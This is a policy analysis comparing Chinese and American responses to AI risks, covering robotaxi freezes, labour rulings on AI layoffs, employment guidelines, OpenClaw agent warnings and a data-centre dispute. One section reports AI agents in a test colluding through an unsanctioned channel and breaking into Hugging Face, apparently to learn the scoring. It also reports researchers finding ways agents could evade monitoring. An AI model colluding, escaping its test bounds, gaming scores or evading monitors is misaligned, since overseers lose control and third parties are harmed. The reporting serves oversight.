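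Regulators finished an industry-wide safety review in late June, and some cities began issuing robotaxi permits again in July. Shenzhen's government also lowered the barriers to entry. The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026) reports that neither Baidu nor the government had disclosed details of the cause. Local police had said only that a system fault was likely. The freeze is good evidence that China can stop an industry from expanding within weeks, but the review is much weaker evidence that the problem was fixed, because nobody outside can check.

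The evidence for limits on delivery robots is thin. In November 2025, one industry representative in Beijing told Scanlon that Meituan, China's largest food delivery platform, had limited its use of driverless delivery vehicles because the government wanted to protect its millions of couriers. If such pressure exists, it doesn't amount to a general ban. Yicai Global's *China's Courier Hubs Embrace Driverless Delivery Amid Rising Costs, Producer Discounts* reported that courier outlets, which carry parcels, were using around 15,000 driverless vehicles at the end of July, apparently in 2025. *Workers in China worry over being replaced* (Chan and Fu, 2026) reported that food delivery robots were also spreading across the country in August 2026.

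### Dismissing workers because of AI

Chinese labour law lets an employer end a contract if there has been a "major change in the objective circumstances" on which the contract was based. Several companies have argued that the arrival of AI is such a change, but this argument failed in two well-publicised cases.

The first case went to arbitration in Beijing. A technology company had replaced a map data collector with an automated system, and the arbitrator ruled that a major change must be unforeseeable and outside the company's control, such as a natural disaster or new government policy. Adopting AI was the company's own choice, so it had to pay 791,815 yuan (about $114,000), according to Stephen G. in *China on AI Job Loss*. Beijing's labour bureau published the decision in December 2025 as an example for similar disputes and added that employers should first consider changing the contract,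 retraining the worker or finding them another post.

In the second case, a man named Zhou checked the output of AI models for a company in Hangzhou until the models took over his job. The company offered him a lower post and cut his pay from 25,000 to 15,000 yuan a month. When he refused, it ended his contract and offered him 311,695 yuan, roughly a year's salary. Zhou won more in arbitration. The company sued in August 2025 and lost twice. Xinhua's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* explains that the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court counts events such as a merger or relocation as major changes, but not a switch to AI. The court also thought the pay cut was too large for the reassignment to be a reasonable offer.

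The rulings make it more expensive to dismiss someone abruptly, but China has not banned companies from replacing people with AI. The court rejected the legal ground this company used and the terms it offered, so a company that offers a comparable job might win. Both workers received money rather than their old jobs. A lawyer quoted by KIOS's *A tech worker in China is laid off and replaced by AI* (2026) said that using AI does not automatically justify ending a contract to cut costs.

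The number of workers who benefit from the rules depends on how many complain. Stephen G. points out that companies can avoid the rules by using short-term contracts and agency staff or by not replacing people who leave. Commenters on the Chinese question-and-answer site Zhihu said that most employees would not go to arbitration, partly because a record of it might deter future employers. In their view, a company that breaks the law risks little more than the severance it owed anyway. Sheehan had similar doubts until a friend in China said that workers often bring such cases and win them.

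Layoffs have continued. Chan and Fu describe a Beijing programmer, Fei Zhaojun, whose boss asked him whether AI could soon replace human coders. Two weeks later, Fei and about 160 colleagues lost their jobs. Sheehan guesses that the authorities see legal obstacles to dismissal as a way to slow the transition and gain time.

The timing suggests that officials also wanted to reassure people. The Hangzhou court published its ruling on 28 April 2026, just before International Workers' Day, in a set of example cases about the rights of AI companies and their workers. State media had said the Beijing decision gave workers peace of mind.

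### From a promise to guidelines

On 27 January 2026, China's labour ministry promised an official document on AI's impact on jobs, according to Xinhua's *China to unveil policy to address AI's impact on jobs* (2026). AI Plus had already called for assessments of the risk to employment, and Geopolitechs' *China will release policy document on responding to the impact of AI* reports that Hunan province adopted the same aim in October 2025. A national standard soon gave companies guidance on carrying out such assessments, but Sheehan notes that it was very general and not mandatory.

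The Next Web's *China’s new five-year plan* reports that in June the State Council published a five-year employment plan that ordered research into a system for monitoring AI's effect on jobs and an early-warning mechanism. Guidelines devoted to AI and employment followed on 23 October, nine months after the ministry's promise. They are probably the promised document, although they came from the General Office of the State Council, which outranks the ministry. Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026) lists 18 tasks in six areas, from creating jobs to monitoring risks.

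The most forceful measure is a job-risk assessment before officials approve AI projects with a large impact (Zhang and Fan, 2026, *China Issues 18-Point Plan to Protect Workers From AI Job Losses*). But it covers only fields where companies already need permission to enter the market (Rai, 2026, *What's inside China's 18-point plan to protect workers from AI job losses?*), so an ordinary firm that buys software to replace its bookkeepers would probably not need an assessment.

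The State Council encourages companies in general to try an "unemployment buffer period" when they introduce AI on a large scale, during which they would warn affected employees and help them retrain or find other work. It also wants AI to go first to dangerous and hard-to-fill jobs, and more slowly into labour-intensive industries, as Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026) reports. The Chinese-language newspaper World Journal adds that officials must include AI in their existing plans for preventing mass unemployment. This matters for risk readiness because it makes officials responsible for preparing a response before layoffs happen.

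The weak point is funding for buffer periods, retraining and income support, which an AI-generated summary published with Zhang and Fan's article describes as unspecified. When China closed coal mines between 2016 and 2020, the central government set aside 100 billion yuan for an estimated 1.3 million displaced workers, or about 77,000 yuan each. Local governments were expected to contribute similar sums. Stephen G. doubts they could do so again, because many are deep in debt and some have trouble paying their own staff.

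Some of the reluctance is ideological. Sheehan notes that Xi Jinping has warned against the "idleness-breeding trap of welfarism". But the prominent labour economist Cai Fang argued in February 2026 that Beijing should raise social spending and explore a universal basic income. An official of the state-controlled trade union federation had earlier pointed to stricter measures abroad, including a cap on the share of workers in one position that a company may replace and a tax of up to 3% to fund unemployment benefits. The October guidelines include neither measure, based on the descriptions by Xinhua and Rai.

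### Worry about people worrying

Sheehan argues that China's leaders now worry both that AI will take jobs and that the public fears it will. In his view, the trouble in Wuhan made officials take both concerns seriously.

A leader worried about either unemployment or public anxiety might pay for retraining or slow down automation, but one worried about anxiety could also try to change what people read. Both kinds of response have occurred. In the spring of 2026, the official *Science and Technology Daily* argued that "technological anxiety must also be controllable". It told technology companies not to exaggerate what their products can do, and online platforms to stop promoting the message that people who don't use AI will fall behind. In March, the *People's Daily* ran a commentary on why AI is not taking people's jobs.

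Some of this advice is sensible, since exaggerated advertising frightens people. But calming the public doesn't make anyone's job safer, and a government that succeeds at it may feel less pressure to adopt expensive policies. If a poll showed job fears declining in China, an outsider would have trouble telling whether the policies or the messages had caused it.

Semafor, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that a vice premier was "shaken" in 2025 after China's largest employers privately told him what AI might do to their workforces. The Chinese government has since warned companies not to cut jobs because of AI. Sheehan had heard a rumour that one vice premier, He Lifeng, was worried and had ordered a study, but advises readers to be very sceptical of it.

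### The OpenClaw warnings

With OpenClaw, an AI agent that thousands of people queued to have installed, the problem for Chinese officials was too little public worry rather than too much. According to Concordia AI, the industry ministry warned through its vulnerability database on 5 February 2026 that some versions had "relatively high security risks". A broader warning in March from CNCERT, the national cybersecurity emergency team, covered hidden instructions, malicious add-ons, known software flaws and the danger that the agent misunderstands what its user wants.

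The warnings reached many people who don't usually read security notices. The Ministry of State Security's "Safe Lobster Farming Manual" drew a million views, and WeChat users forwarded a *People's Daily* report on CNCERT's warning over 100,000 times. These numbers don't show how many people changed their settings or removed the software, and some readers may just have enjoyed the lobster joke.

The authorities followed their warnings with instructions. CNCERT wrote separate advice for ordinary users, companies, cloud providers and developers. TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, drafted a guide to using OpenClaw, from installing it to uninstalling it, and an industry alliance began testing the cloud platforms where many people run it. Working with cloud providers makes sense because there are far fewer of them than users.

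On 20 March, TC260 also set up a working group on AI safety, and two weeks later it named agent safety among its priorities for the year. China was already drafting standards for agents, and 13 Chinese companies had signed commitments on agent safety in early February, so the OpenClaw episode does not account for all of this. Concordia AI expects the episode to speed up that work.

Of the Chinese cases, this one comes closest to good risk readiness for a security threat. Several agencies noticed a danger early, explained it in an engaging way and followed up with technical guidance. But they were giving advice about a known product, and none of them had to order a shutdown, decide which agency was in charge or admit to an embarrassing failure.

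### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test run by OpenAI, AI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. The American evaluation group METR published its findings on the agents' behaviour in August, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other had communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

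OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". Separately, two researchers from the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitored its internal agents. According to METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026), they found several ways an agent could avoid the monitoring, and found that OpenAI was not monitoring one major kind of training at all when they began. OpenAI says it now monitors all such training for its most capable models.

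The public therefore knows much more about this incident than about the stalled taxis in Wuhan. But METR is not a government body and can't compel a company to give it access. This openness depended on OpenAI's consent, and another company might refuse.

The federal government had few means to respond. President Trump's voluntary framework for frontier models predates the break-in, and no binding federal rule seems to have followed by early December.

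On 16 November, about four months after the break-in, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). The suit might lead to penalties, or to stricter practice at other companies that want to avoid a similar claim, but it could take years and its outcome is uncertain.

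It is unclear whether public feeling influenced the decision to sue. By November, polls showed that most Americans feared what AI might do, and a popular lawsuit carries little political risk for a state government. But a state also has reasons to sue over a serious security failure regardless of public opinion. In Wuhan, by contrast, the authorities were trying to calm the public with the freeze.

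### A data centre in Arizona

The effect of public opposition is easier to see in disputes over data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on. In June 2025, the elected supervisors of Pima County, Arizona, approved the sale of land for a large complex called Project Blue. The developer wanted the city of Tucson to annex the site, which would have given it access to city water. Residents of the desert city filled public meetings to object to how much water and electricity the complex would use. In August, the city council voted unanimously against the plan.

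After the vote, the developer proposed a design that would cool the computers without city water and continued the project outside the city limits. The opponents therefore influenced the part of the project that the council controlled, but had much less effect on the rest.

The complaints against data centres had little to do with what AI itself might do. Blocking a data centre over its water use does not make AI models safer, and the developer can build elsewhere. Such victories are therefore not evidence that America is ready for AI's dangers.

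### How worry reaches policy

The table compares the cases in which there is a rough date for both the start of the problem and the response.

| Case | Starting point | Government action | Time between | Role of public feeling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wuhan taxi dispute | Taxi company's letter, late June 2024 | Permit freeze, second half of 2024 | Up to six months | Main reason |
| Wuhan breakdown | Cars stop, 31 March 2026 | Permit freeze, April 2026 | Less than a month | In the background |
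| AI and jobs in China | Ministry's promise, January 2026 | Guidelines, October 2026 | Nine months | Large |
| Hugging Face break-in | July 2026 | California's lawsuit, November 2026 | About four months | Unclear |
| Project Blue | County approval, June 2025 | City's refusal, August 2025 | Less than two months | Main reason |

These times don't show that one system is faster. A permit freeze, a lawsuit and a council vote take different amounts of work, and it isn't known how long the October guidelines had been in preparation before the ministry mentioned them.

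In the United States, worried people can appeal to elected officials or go to court. This works best for local grievances, as in Tucson, where residents knew which council to lobby and what to ask for. National elections are a weaker route for extreme risks, since few voters put AI among their top issues even when they think it could end humanity. States can act without waiting for Congress, as California did. Journalists and outside researchers can also keep an incident in public view for longer than the company would like.

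People in China can't vote out the leadership, but leaders who fear unrest have a reason to listen to them. Scanlon cites field experiments in which local governments answered 36% of queries in China and 22% in the United States, though an answer doesn't mean that policy changed. Sheehan adds that a government with tight censorship also learns what people are angry about, because its censors have to read the posts they remove.

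The Chinese press can also start the process. In September 2020, the magazine *Renwu* published an investigation of delivery drivers whose apps gave them so little time that they had to break traffic rules. The article caused an outcry, state media took up the criticism, and in the summer of 2021 the government told platforms to loosen their time limits and make sure drivers earned at least the minimum wage. This took less than a year, which is quick for national rules in any country. Stephen G. treats the case as a precedent for AI and jobs.

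This route has a serious weakness because it depends on anger becoming visible before censors or caution suppress it, and on leaders responding to the cause of the anger and not just to the anger. A worker's complaint may also get no further than the first office it reaches, because local officials need local companies to grow, even though Beijing expects them to enforce labour law and keep the peace.

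All these cases became public, so they exclude any problems that officials solved quietly and any Chinese incidents that censors kept out of the news.

Visibility also matters because people can complain early if they know they stand to lose something, as taxi drivers and Tucson's residents did before the worst had happened. Loss of control has no such group, because the people it would harm don't know who they are. The OpenClaw case shows that specialists can raise the alarm without public pressure, at least when the remedy is easy. As far as is known, no government in these cases had to stop an AI system that was still spreading and doing damage.
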